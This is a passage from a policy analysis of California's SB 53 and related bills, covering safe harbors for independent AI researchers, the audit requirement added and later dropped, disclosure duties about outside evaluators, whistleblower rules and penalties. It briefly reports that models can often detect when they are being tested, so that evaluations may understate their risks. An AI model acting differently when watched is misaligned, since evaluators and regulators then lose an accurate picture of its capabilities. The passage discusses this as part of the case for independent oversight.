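A second objection is that academics already publish much research on jailbreaks and other flaws. Klyman and colleagues answer that much of it comes from laboratories with direct ties to the companies, and that researchers without those ties may not take the risk. Companies also run their own researcher access programs, but Longpre and colleagues object that a company can choose people who share its views and may not reply to the others.

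Some people also confused this proposal with protection for developers. *LawAI’s Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) called safe harbors that limit tort liability (the duty to compensate people one has harmed) "a risky bet" while the size of AI risks is so uncertain. A footnote in the final report explains that its safe harbor protects researchers, not developers. The confusion is understandable, because a separate California bill that year, SB 813, would have created voluntary third-party certification. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that the bill's backers were reconsidering what legal protection participating companies would receive.

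### What commenters said about the evaluation market

Several commenters on the draft doubted that third-party evaluation was ready for a large role. They said the field was immature, with no agreed standards and little science of measurement behind its tests, and that evaluators had trouble getting access to models. Others questioned whether the state had enough technical expertise to oversee AI, and a few doubted that meaningful oversight was possible.

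The group largely shared the concern about standards. Bommasani and colleagues describe current evaluation methods as "nascent and ad hoc" and warn that models can often detect when they are being tested, so a test may underestimate the harm a model could do in real use. They suggest states could rely on federal AI institutions to run standardized evaluations, but do not explain how to build a supply of competent private evaluators.

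These comments support different timing for different policies. A shortage of qualified firms and agreed standards is a good reason to delay compulsory audits. Poor access is a reason to act sooner, since evaluators are unlikely to develop better methods if they can't examine the models. A safe harbor can be useful before the market matures because it doesn't require anyone to certify anything.

### Whether the report recommends compulsory audits

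The report neither recommends nor rejects compulsory audits. Its executive summary states that it "does not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation or regulation". The report mentions the bills in New York and Illinois that would have required annual third-party audits, without endorsing or criticizing them.

The working group is firmer about publication, writing that transparency "begins with requirements on industry to publish information". It says developers should disclose more about subjects including safety practices, security and pre-release testing. For outside evaluations, it wants the public to know how much time and access the evaluators had, whether the developer paid them, and whether they were free to publish their findings.

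The group calls outside evaluation "essential" and independent verification "necessary", but the practical measures it proposes are legal protection for researchers and better channels for reporting flaws. It doesn't say how often an audit should happen, who would be qualified to perform one, or what standard they should apply. Elsewhere it mentions third-party assessment as one of the obligations a law might impose on developers above a certain threshold, so it clearly considered a mandate possible.

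The report therefore recommends making outside assessment easier and leaves legislators to decide whether to require it. Both supporters and opponents of mandatory audits can cite the report, because it states that transparency alone is insufficient but does not include an audit in its specific proposals. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presented SB 53 as an attempt to implement the report and used the report to justify adding audits from 2030. The committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) still described the bill that way in September, after legislators had removed the audits.

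That description was only partly accurate. The group had named two protections that would help people verify what developers claim, and SB 53 includes the one for whistleblowers but not the one for outside researchers.

### The safe harbor since 2025

California does not appear to have enacted a safe harbor for evaluators since then. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, published by the advocacy project disclose.io in August 2026, reviewed ten state bills and laws, including SB 53, and found no safe harbor for good-faith security research in any of them. The review is mostly about people who use AI models to test other computer systems, which differs slightly from testing the models themselves. But it also found that where these bills mention "good faith", the term applies to statements by developers or reports by employees, never to independent testing.

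Newsom signed two further laws on 9 September 2026, a new version of SB 813 and AB 1405. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes SB 813 as a framework for independent assessments in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets criteria for designating verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) gives a similar account. Both laws set rules for professional auditors, and neither news article mentions protection for a researcher who tests a model without the developer's permission.

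Federal protection is also limited. The Justice Department's 2022 policy guides prosecutors but gives researchers no right they can enforce in court, and companies can still sue them. The copyright exemption for security research offers no defense under other laws.

Some companies have made voluntary promises instead. HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for finding security flaws, now offers a safe harbor for AI research that companies can adopt. Participants agree not to take legal action over good-faith research and to support researchers if someone else does. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control. OpenAI selects the outside testers in its network, some of whom may work as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic asks researchers to do only what is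 needed to prove a flaw exists and to coordinate with the company before publishing it.

Further voluntary progress may be slow. In 2024, several companies told Klyman and colleagues that they would not change their policies until the government compelled them to.

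## What the drafting record of SB 53 shows

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The Senate passed that version 37–0 in May 2025. Wiener added the disclosure duties on 8 July, three weeks after the working group published its final report, so the May vote is weak evidence that senators supported them.

An Assembly committee added a yearly audit requirement to SB 53 on 16 July. By 5 September, legislators had removed it and most of the required detail about outside assessments. On 12 September, when the Assembly voted, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) still listed 5 September as the date of the latest amendments, and the law Newsom signed matches the 5 September version.

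| | 8 July print | Amendments agreed on 16 July | 5 September print | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations | Same, if revenue exceeds $100 million | Same, if revenue exceeds $500 million | As in September |
| Compliance audit | None | Yearly from 2030 | None | None |
| Transparency report on outside assessments | Results, time and extent of access, independence, limits on the work and on disclosure | Same, plus why the evidence supports the results | Summary of the extent of third-party involvement | As in September |
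| Whether outsiders could reproduce the developer's assessments | Developer must say | Developer must say | No duty | No duty |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Public | Public | Confidential summaries to Cal OES | As in September |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Some employees, no contractors | As in September |
| Ban on silencing firms that assess risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
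| Maximum penalty | Left blank | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |

### What developers would have disclosed about outside assessments

The July bill would have told the public much more about each outside assessment. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a developer that contracted with a third party to assess a model's risks would have had to publish the following when it released the model:

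- the results, and what the developer did about any risks;
- how much time and access the third party had before release;
- whether the third party was independent;
- any limits the developer placed on the assessment, or on what the third party could tell the public or government officials.

This is close to what the working group had asked for. Suppose a developer hires a firm to find out whether a new model can carry out a cyberattack. The firm gets four days, may test the model only with all its safeguards on, and agrees by contract not to publish anything. It finds nothing alarming. The July bill would have required the developer to disclose all three limits, and a sensible reader would have given the reassuring result less weight.

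The enacted law requires less. In the law firm Mayer Brown's (2025) list of required items, the only item about outsiders is the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. The list does not include the evaluators' access, independence or freedom to speak.

The July duty also had gaps. It covered only third parties under contract, so a developer would not have had to disclose testing by a university group without one. The bill also did not define "independent", which left developers to decide whether a firm they were paying qualified. But a reader who knew about the contract and its restrictions could have judged the firm's independence for themselves.

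The September amendments also removed a requirement that developers disclose how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments. The disclosure would have been useful even for a model that no outsider had tested, because it would have shown whether anyone could check the developer's work later.

One of the July amendments that could help outsiders survived in part. The committee wanted developers to publish the capability thresholds at which they would consider a model dangerous, partly so that outside experts could test models against them. The enacted law requires large developers to describe how they define and assess these thresholds.

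### Protection for evaluators and their firms

The July bill's whistleblower chapter protected outside evaluators by counting contractors, freelancers and unpaid advisers as "employees" if they worked on catastrophic risk. A developer could not stop them from reporting such a risk, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and could not retaliate against them if they did.

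The other protection covered firms that assessed catastrophic risk for a developer. The developer could not use a contract or policy to prevent such a firm or its staff from reporting the same concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself. The firm needed reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic risk or a violation.

The clause for firms was the weaker of the two. It banned contracts that silenced a firm but, unlike the protection for individuals, did not mention retaliation, so a developer could apparently have stopped hiring a firm that reported it. A small testing company that depended on a few developers for most of its income might have kept quiet despite the ban. The clause also did not give firms a right to speak to journalists or publish their findings.

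Both protections were gone from the bill by September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that the bill did not protect third parties "such as red-teamers or auditors" because it no longer covered contractors. Red-teamers test a model by attacking it. The committee's list of changes does not separately mention the clause for firms.

The protection for developers' own staff also became narrower. It now covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected when reporting a danger rather than a violation, they need reasonable cause to believe that the danger is "specific and substantial".

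The protections and disclosures dropped from the July bill would have reinforced each other. An evaluator who found a serious problem could have told the Attorney General despite a confidentiality agreement, and the public would have known that the agreement existed. SB 53 as enacted provides neither safeguard, though other laws might still protect some of these evaluators.

### The audit added on 16 July

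The committee proposed the audit and Wiener accepted it. From 1 January 2030, every large developer would have had to hire an independent third-party auditor at least once a year. The auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety and security protocol, listed any substantial failures during the previous year, and identified any part of the protocol that was too unclear to judge compliance.

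This check for clarity was a good idea, because a company could otherwise pass its audit by making vague promises, such as to apply "appropriate" safeguards before release. An auditor checking for clarity might have caught the kind of wording that led to OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project. However, the clause did not require developers to rewrite the passages that auditors criticized.

The developer would have had to give the auditor everything it had produced to comply with the law, and any other material the auditor reasonably needed. The auditor would have had to employ or hire at least one expert in corporate compliance and at least one in the technical safety of frontier AI models. The auditor would have had to send the Attorney General a high-level summary within 30 days of finishing the audit, and the developer would have had to keep the full report for five years.

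The draft audit clause in SB 53 was much narrower than the one in SB 1047. Auditors under SB 1047 would have had to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, while auditors under SB 53 would only have compared the developer's conduct with its own promises. The committee explained that it wanted an auditing industry that could also evaluate whether developers were using appropriate methods to reduce catastrophic risk, but the clause didn't require auditors to do that.

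The public would also have learned less than under SB 1047, which would have made developers publish a redacted audit report. The July clause exempted even the summaries from California's public records law, and the Attorney General's annual report would have included only anonymized, aggregated information from them. A customer might have read that some developers had broken their own rules, but not which ones. The Attorney General could have shared the summaries with the governor, the legislature and other agencies, so the audit would mainly have helped officials.

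A developer with more than $100 million in revenue might also have found it cheaper to skip the audit than to pay for it. The July amendments capped the penalty at $100,000 for a knowing violation that created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. An auditor who broke the rules faced a fine of up to $10,000.

### Why the committee wanted audits

The committee mainly argued that companies shouldn't assess themselves without independent oversight, comparing this to letting students grade their own exams. It also relied heavily on the working group's case for third-party assessment, and noted that New York's legislature had just passed a version of the RAISE Act with an audit requirement.

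The committee sometimes claimed more than the working group had. For example, it said the group believed that earlier independent audits could have changed the course of the climate crisis. In the passage the committee quoted, the group suggested only that better third-party assessment could have helped policymakers make more thoughtful decisions.

The committee had a better argument about timing. It acknowledged that AI auditing was undeveloped and that the same concern had come up over other bills, including two by its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. But it thought government should help useful markets grow when ordinary economic forces did not support them. If SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and audits began in January 2030, new auditing firms would have four years to prepare and could be confident of finding customers.

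This is a reasonable answer to a shortage of auditors, because few firms will train staff for work that nobody has to buy. It is a less convincing answer to the lack of standards. SB 1047 would have had a state agency write rules for auditors, but the July clause assigned no one to write standards, accredit auditors or define independence. Auditors would have needed fewer standards to check a developer against its own protocol, but they would still have had to decide how serious a failure must be before compliance was no longer "substantial". Firms might have set different thresholds, and developers could have hired the most lenient.

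### What changed in September

According to the committee's September analysis, legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The analysis lists the removal of the audit requirement first. Legislators also simplified the disclosure duties, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and allowed developers to send Cal OES confidential summaries of the risks of internal models instead of publishing their assessments.

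They also exempted developers' statements from the ban on false or misleading statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Without an audit, this ban is one of the main reasons to believe what a developer publishes. The exception is defensible because honest scientists can be wrong about a new model, but it means the state also has to argue about good faith and reasonableness in court.

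The top penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, but the July amendments had reserved the $10 million maximum for a developer that knowingly created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe and had done so before. The maximum for a first such violation was already $1 million.

The maximum penalty for less serious violations rose. Under the July version of the bill, a developer that knowingly broke its own protocol without endangering anyone would have faced a penalty of at most $100,000. The enacted law raised that limit to $1 million, although the penalty must depend on the severity of the violation. The July version capped the penalty for unknowingly publishing a document late at $10,000, and waived it for a first violation that the developer corrected within 30 days of a notice. The September bill dropped that grace period.

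Some of the other changes made the bill stricter. The 8 July version required large developers to "write, implement" and publish their protocols. The September version explicitly requires them to comply with their frameworks, though it removes the auditor who would have checked whether they did. It also requires them to review their frameworks every year, and requires smaller frontier developers to publish basic information about their models.

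In the short run, the lost disclosures probably matter more than the lost audit. The audit clause would not have required any auditor to start work before 2030, while the duty to describe evaluators' access and independence would have applied to models released from January 2026. The disclosures would also have created a public record of how developers treat outside evaluators, which legislators could have used when deciding how to regulate auditors.

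### What the trade associations asked for

On 12 July, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce wrote to Wiener asking him to drop the separate transparency report and let developers use model cards, with only "a high-level summary of evaluations" and of any third-party involvement. The enacted law closely resembles this proposal, as it lets developers use a system card and requires summaries. In September, the Chamber and two other trade associations thanked Wiener for reducing the detail in the frameworks and changing the transparency reports to summaries. The coalition's influence on the disclosure duties is fairly well documented, although others may have asked for the same thing.

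The coalition objected to calling contractors "employees" because this might cause confusion about their legal status elsewhere. It suggested the term "covered person" for both employees and contractors, which would have kept contractors protected. The legislature instead adopted "covered employee" and left contractors out. Somebody may have asked for this privately, or the drafters may have gone further than anyone requested.

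The coalition can't have been objecting to the audit in its July letter, because the committee added the audit four days later. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee approved the strengthened bill 9–0 despite renewed objections from the technology industry.

On 21 August, the Business Software Alliance (2025) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that the audit requirement was premature, even with a start date of 2030. It said companies had few ways to identify a competent auditor, auditors had no uniform standards to apply, and the bill's definitions were too vague for anyone to check compliance. It recommended internal impact assessments and NIST's voluntary guidance on managing AI risk instead.

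Some of these objections would apply better to a different kind of audit. Under the clause, auditors would have checked whether a company had kept its promises, while the alliance worried that they could not yet "assure the performance of an AI system". A developer could also have made compliance easier to check by defining vague terms in its own protocol. But the alliance was right that the bill did not explain how to recognize a qualified auditor.

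The alliance also worried about trade secrets, personal data and the security risk of giving outsiders access to AI systems. It complained that the bill offered no protection for confidential information in the auditor's summary. This was partly true, since the bill gave developers no right to redact a summary before the Attorney General received it. But the bill did keep the summaries out of public records and prohibit the Attorney General from revealing trade secrets in the annual report.

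In a letter to Newsom on 12 August, the Consumer Technology Association objected to the timing and scope of SB 53's transparency reports, but made its argument about immature auditors against SB 503, a bill on AI in health care (CTA, 2025). The committee that added audits to SB 53 had added them to SB 503 on the same day. This suggests that the committee was interested in AI audits generally, and that the idea did not come from Wiener or his allies.

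### What the AI companies, sponsors and governor wanted

Neither the committee's July analysis nor its September analysis lists OpenAI as a registered supporter or opponent. OpenAI and Microsoft were members of the Business Software Alliance, but we can't infer from this that either company asked for the audit requirement to be removed. The alliance had dozens of members, including the accounting firm EY, which might have gained business from mandatory audits. When the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked at the September hearing why the large platforms had not taken a position, Wiener replied that he couldn't speak for them.

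Anthropic was not listed as a supporter in July but was by 11 September, after the audit requirement had been removed. In its letter, it praised the bill for using disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year. It argued that, without a legal requirement, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. The letter does not mention audits. In 2024, Anthropic had thought that a well-run audit requirement could be useful, so its support for the final bill doesn't show that it wanted the audit removed.

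The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. In July, before the bill contained an audit requirement, the Secure AI Project and its allies wrote a letter supporting it. They emphasized publication, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and told legislators that the bill required little compared with what companies already did voluntarily. They did not request an audit in the letter, though they may have welcomed the requirement when the committee added it.

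Newsom's office took part in the later negotiations, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the September hearing. Wiener said he had worked intensively with "stakeholders including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode said the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. Neither said what the administration had requested.

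No public statement from Newsom's office shows whether he demanded the removal of the audit. He had vetoed a bill with an audit a year earlier, but his veto message did not criticize audits. He may have insisted on the removal, or Wiener may have removed the audit on his own to reduce the risk of a second veto.

Nobody at the hearing mentioned the audit. Wiener listed many of the changes to the bill, including the new revenue threshold, the simpler disclosures and the $1 million penalty, but not the removal of the audit requirement or of protection for contractors. Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had called audits "essential" in July, praised the whistleblower provisions and CalCompute. The committee approved the bill 12–1.

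The concessions did not end the main trade associations' opposition. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further, and the Business Software Alliance remained opposed. The committee warned, however, that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

### When the audit disappeared

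The date of the audit section's removal affects who might have been responsible. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), dated 26 August, still lists a section on independent audits. The California Legislature's (2025) analysis of the 2 September print describes five of the six changes the committee had highlighted in July but omits the audit. According to the same analysis, contractors still had whistleblower protection.

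This suggests that legislators removed the audit by 2 September and the protection for contractors a few days later. If so, the final round of negotiations that Billen described may not have ended the audit. The Business Software Alliance's letter, which went to the Appropriations Committee less than two weeks before the new print, would be a more likely influence, though the timing alone doesn't prove that it persuaded anyone.

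The evidence for the earlier date is also imperfect. Parts of the 2 September analysis repeat the July text, including an outdated statement that the bill did not specify a penalty. Another floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025) covers the 5 September print. It lists the removal of the audit requirement among "recent amendments", which could refer to amendments made on either date.

Cost to the state is a less likely explanation. The Department of Justice expected to need about $2 million a year and eight staff for its duties under an earlier version of the bill, and said it could not absorb the expense. But developers would have paid for the audits, and the department would only have had to handle the summaries and enforce the requirement.

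Some press accounts of the signing incorrectly said that SB 53 requires audits from 2030. The date probably comes from the July version of the bill. By the final votes, which LegiScan records as 59–7 in the Assembly on 12 September and 29–8 in the Senate the next day, the bill had no audit requirement.

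## What SB 53 requires developers to say about outside evaluators

After legislators removed the audit requirement, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) addressed outside evaluators in two short clauses, which apply only to large frontier developers. Section 22757.12(a)(5) requires a developer's framework to describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. Section 22757.12(c)(2)(C) requires the transparency report for each new or substantially modified model to summarize "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

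Neither clause requires a developer to use an outside evaluator. The statute requires only that developers describe their approach, which could be to use none. The Brookings explainer *What is California's AI safety law?* overstates the requirement when it says that frameworks must "include independent assessments".

Both clauses concern people who assess risks and safeguards, so they may not cover a compliance audit. If a developer hired an accounting firm to check whether staff followed its framework, and the firm found that they often did not, the developer probably would not have to mention the audit unless it had promised one in the framework. But if it kept claiming to follow the framework, it could violate SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about compliance. Having read the audit, it could hardly argue that it made the claim in good faith.

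### Firm and vague promises

The framework clause matters mainly because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. When the committee approved the bill in July 2025, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said developers would define and publish their own protocols, "and then they will have to follow them", Bloomberg Law reported.

How much a commitment binds a developer depends on how the developer words it. Two companies might write these sentences about outside testing:

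- "An outside evaluator will test every new frontier model for at least 20 business days before release."
- "We engage external experts where appropriate."

If the first company releases a model after ten days of outside testing, the Attorney General can prove the violation using the contract and the dates of the testing and release. The Attorney General has a harder case if the second company never hires an outside tester, because the state has to show that outside testing was appropriate in a particular case, and the company can respond that it judged otherwise.

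A lawyer who wants to limit the company's legal exposure will therefore prefer the second sentence, even if the company intends to give every evaluator a month, because the company can still do so without promising it. Developers with the best practices have the most to lose by putting them in writing, so SB 53 may reward vague drafting.

Some parts of the law suggest that a vague disclosure could violate it. A developer can be liable for failing to publish a "compliant document", and a statement as vague as "where appropriate" might not count as describing an approach. Courts must construe the act liberally, and its findings state that some developers' reporting was not "consistent and sufficient". But the July print of the bill, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, required protocols to describe each topic "in specific detail". The enacted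 law omits those words, which makes it harder to argue that vagueness is itself a violation.

European rules may also encourage firmer promises. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which calls for independent external evaluation. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI companies' staff from the evaluation organization METR, notes that the code makes an exception for models "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release, adequate documentation and, where security allows, versions of the model with minimal safeguards. A company that copied these terms into its California framework would give California's Attorney General a precise standard to enforce, so a cautious company could keep the two documents separate.

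A developer can also withdraw a commitment by changing its framework. It must publish any material change and its justification within 30 days, but the law sets no standard for what justifies a change. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that a company could quickly drop a commitment this way, even at the expense of public safety.

The 30-day window for publishing changes may make this even easier. A developer could drop its promise of outside testing on a Monday, release a model on Tuesday without that testing, and publish the new framework four weeks later. The Attorney General could respond that the developer had to comply with the framework on its website until the new one was published. The statute does not settle which version applies in the meantime.

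ARI points out that SB 53 does not itself require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it has identified. If an outside evaluator finds that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, SB 53 requires the developer to add safeguards only if its framework committed it to do so.

### Who counts as a third-party evaluator

A paid contractor almost certainly counts as a third party, although the law does not define the term. The law's definition of "deploy" uses "third party" for anyone outside the company who receives a model, including paying customers, so a contract does not seem to disqualify anyone. The July print supports the same reading, because it referred to "a third party that contracts with a large developer" and separately required the developer to disclose whether that third party was independent. That disclosure would have been pointless if third parties had to be independent.

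A developer can therefore report a hired firm's assessment as third-party involvement without adding that it paid the firm.

It is less clear whether a sister company can count as a third-party evaluator. SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates toward the $500 million threshold, but it does not exclude affiliates from being evaluators. Still, a developer that described a subsidiary as a third-party evaluator without disclosing the connection would risk breaking the ban on misleading statements.

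A government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute is a third party in the ordinary sense, and the law does not exclude it. A US federal body might be different in practice because, according to the text in AGORA, the act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a developer. If a federal agency tested a model under a contract that kept its role secret, the developer might not have to reveal that the test took place. The act has no similar exception for contracts with foreign governments.

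Independent researchers who test a model on their own initiative will rarely appear in a transparency report. The report is due by the day the model is released, and most of these researchers cannot start testing until then. Their findings might appear in the report on a later version, but only if the developer chooses to use them in its own assessment. Giving evaluators early access does not itself trigger a report, because the law does not count it as deployment.

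### Whether "none" is a lawful answer

Published summaries of the bill support the reading that a developer may lawfully report using no outside evaluators. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill prescribed no standards and simply required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*, likewise refers to the involvement of third-party evaluators "(if any)".

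A developer takes a greater risk by omitting outside evaluators from its transparency report than by stating that it used none. SB 53 requires the report to summarize the extent of their involvement, so a report without that summary arguably does not comply.

Answering "none" is also risky for a developer whose framework promised outside testing. The developer would satisfy the disclosure clause but publicly admit that it had broken its framework. This is the main way the two clauses reinforce each other, and it works only if the promise was firm.

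### What "extent" covers

Law firms disagree about how much a developer must disclose. ZwillGen summarizes the duty as stating "whether third-party evaluators were involved", while Goodwin refers to "descriptions of third-party involvement".

ZwillGen's version seems too narrow because "extent" ordinarily means how much. A generous reading could include the number of evaluators, the risks they examined, how long they had, and what they could see. The instruction to construe the act liberally supports this reading.

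The drafting history supports a narrower reading of "extent". A developer can argue that legislators would not have removed the detailed list in the July version of the bill if they had wanted the word to cover time, access, independence and restrictions. The law also requires only a summary. The safest conclusion is that a developer must indicate roughly which parts of its assessment involved outsiders, but probably does not have to disclose an evaluator's hours, fees or contract terms.

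The developer must also summarize the results of the risk assessments it conducted under its framework. If an outside evaluator ran one of those assessments, the duty should cover the evaluator's results too, even if a contract prevents the evaluator from publishing them. A developer could try to avoid this by treating the outside test as separate from the assessments its framework requires, which is easier if the framework never said what outside evaluators would do.

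### Three developers

Alder, Birch and Cedar are invented companies that are all large frontier developers. Each releases a frontier model and promises in its framework to use external experts "where appropriate".

Alder does all its testing itself. Birch hires a firm to test whether its model can carry out a cyberattack, gives the firm four days, and keeps a veto over anything the firm wants to publish. Cedar hires a firm for the same purpose but gives it six weeks and internal documents about the model's safeguards, and lets it publish what it likes.

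| | Outside involvement | What the enacted law probably requires in the transparency report | What the July 2025 print would have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | None | A statement that no outside evaluators took part | Nothing in the transparency report, but the framework would have had to state how far outsiders could reproduce Alder's assessments |
| Birch | Four days, with a veto over publication | A statement that an outside evaluator tested the model for cyberattacks, with a summary of the results | The four days, the kind of access, whether the firm was independent, and the veto |
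| Cedar | Six weeks, with internal documents | The same as Birch | The six weeks, the access to documents, whether the firm was independent, and the absence of restrictions |

Under the enacted law, Birch and Cedar can publish the same sentence about their evaluators, so a reader cannot tell that Cedar's had 30 working days and Birch's had four, a fifth of what the EU code recommends. Birch also looks considerably better than Alder, although four days of testing under a veto may have added little. A developer can therefore get credit for outside testing while allowing very little of it.

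Cedar is free to publish the details voluntarily and has good reason to, since they are flattering. But committing to the same practice in its framework would be risky. If Cedar amended its framework to guarantee evaluators six weeks with every new model, then gave the next evaluator only five because the release date had moved, it would violate its framework and could owe up to $1 million. Birch could give its next evaluator four days again without violating its own framework.

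The July print would have reduced this problem without requiring anyone to make promises. Both companies would have had to report what access they gave evaluators, so Birch could not have used a vague framework to hide how short its test was. Birch could still have kept its veto, as long as it disclosed the veto.

### False statements

Exaggerating would put Birch at much greater legal risk than using the plain sentence in the table. SB 53 bars a large developer from making materially misleading statements about its management of catastrophic risk, as well as about its compliance with its framework. If Birch wrote that "independent experts thoroughly tested" its model, the Attorney General could argue that the four days and the veto made this misleading.

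The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith probably protects judgments, such as a claim that a safeguard is effective, more than statements of fact. If a developer says its evaluator had six weeks of access when the contract allowed four days, it will be much harder to show that the claim was reasonable. Disclosures about access would therefore be some of the easiest to enforce, but developers can leave them out.

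The ban could even encourage developers to leave them out. In the comments on the forum post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, one reader argued that the risk of liability gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Another guessed that the state would struggle to prove in court that a statement was unreasonable or made in bad faith. Others replied that developers cannot stay silent, because they have to publish frameworks and summaries of their assessments. The first reader answered that companies can still stay silent in interviews and blog posts.

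The reply is stronger for risk assessments than for outside evaluators. The law requires developers to say so little about outside evaluators that most of the useful detail is voluntary, so a developer can avoid nearly all the legal risk by writing one accurate sentence. The good-faith exception does let an honest developer say more without fearing a penalty for every mistake.

### Redactions and models in internal use

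Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A confidentiality agreement with an evaluator is not itself a permitted reason for redaction, and the length of a test seems unlikely to qualify as a trade secret.

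A developer will rarely need to redact anything about its evaluators, because the law requires only a summary. Birch would have to justify blacking out the sentence "the evaluator had four days", but it could leave that sentence out of the summary without explanation. SB 53 also lacks SB 1047's rule that the Attorney General could request unredacted documents, although the Attorney General might obtain them in a lawsuit.

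The public learns even less about models that a company uses only internally. Large developers send Cal OES summaries, normally every three months, but these do not have to mention outside evaluators. The law exempts the summaries from public records requests and limits access within Cal OES to staff with a specific need to know.

Goodwin states that developers may redact these summaries too. This seems doubtful, because the redaction clause applies when a developer "publishes documents", and a confidential report to a state agency is not a publication. It is also unclear what Cal OES would do with the summaries, even if they are unredacted. The law requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports, but not the summaries. It also does not list the summaries among the reports that Cal OES may send to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies.

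An outside evaluator could therefore spend months examining a powerful internal model without the public learning of it. The framework clause helps somewhat, because a developer that promises outside assessments of its internal models has to keep that promise, though the public may have no document showing whether it did.

### Penalties

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold and 0.01 percent for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

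A penalty of this size may be less than a company would gain by breaking a promise. Suppose a company with $500 million in revenue expects a new model to increase its sales by 10 percent, or $50 million a year. Its framework promises four weeks of outside testing, which would delay the release by four weeks. The delay costs it about $3.8 million in sales, nearly four times the largest possible penalty for a single violation. (Sales are not profit, so the real gain from skipping the test would be smaller.)

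The total could be larger if a court counted several violations. A developer that skipped a promised test and then claimed in its transparency report to have followed its framework would have committed at least two, by breaking the promise and by making a false statement. But the law does not specify how to count violations when, for example, a developer breaks the same promise for five versions of one model.

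Bad publicity would probably worry a developer more than the fine. A developer could lose customers and employees if the state sued it for lying about safety, and the lawsuit might attract other regulators' attention. This deterrent depends on whether the Attorney General is willing to sue. A customer who relied on a false claim about outside testing cannot sue under SB 53, and neither can an evaluator whose work the developer misrepresented. They may have remedies under other laws, which the act leaves in place.

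### Whether anyone would notice a violation

The most common criticism of the law is that nobody has to check what developers publish. ARI argues that the state will have to rely on news reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions, so it risks enforcing the law only in "fairly egregious cases". The group also quotes Newsom saying the bill "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* gives SB 53 the second-lowest of four ratings for accountability, partly because the law does not mandate independent audits. The paper concludes that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions".

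Stanford's phrase understates the law, because a developer that publishes a firm intention must then carry it out. ARI's criticism is harder to answer. People might soon notice if a developer promised an outside test and never held one. But if it gave the evaluator an older version of the model, or withheld a document it had promised to share, its transparency report could look the same as if it had kept its word.

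Supporters of disclosure can reply that employees will notice some of these violations. The risk staff SB 53 still protects can report a violation to the Attorney General without showing that it was dangerous. Kodama and Chen add that older California law protects all California-based employees who report violations of SB 53 to a government agency, including breaches of a published safety policy. If a covered employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

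This is a fairly strong protection, and several employees would know about a violation such as a missing outside test. It is weaker for problems that only the evaluator sees. An evaluator may know better than anyone that the developer cut its access short, but SB 53's whistleblower rules do not protect evaluators. Employees also cannot report a broken commitment if the developer never put that commitment in its framework.

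Anyone can catch some violations without inside information by checking whether the outside test promised in a developer's framework appears in its latest system card. The transparency report must also summarize the other steps the developer took to fulfill its framework, so an omission would stand out. The Midas Project based its complaint against OpenAI on a similar comparison, though the argument over ambiguous wording shows the method's limits.

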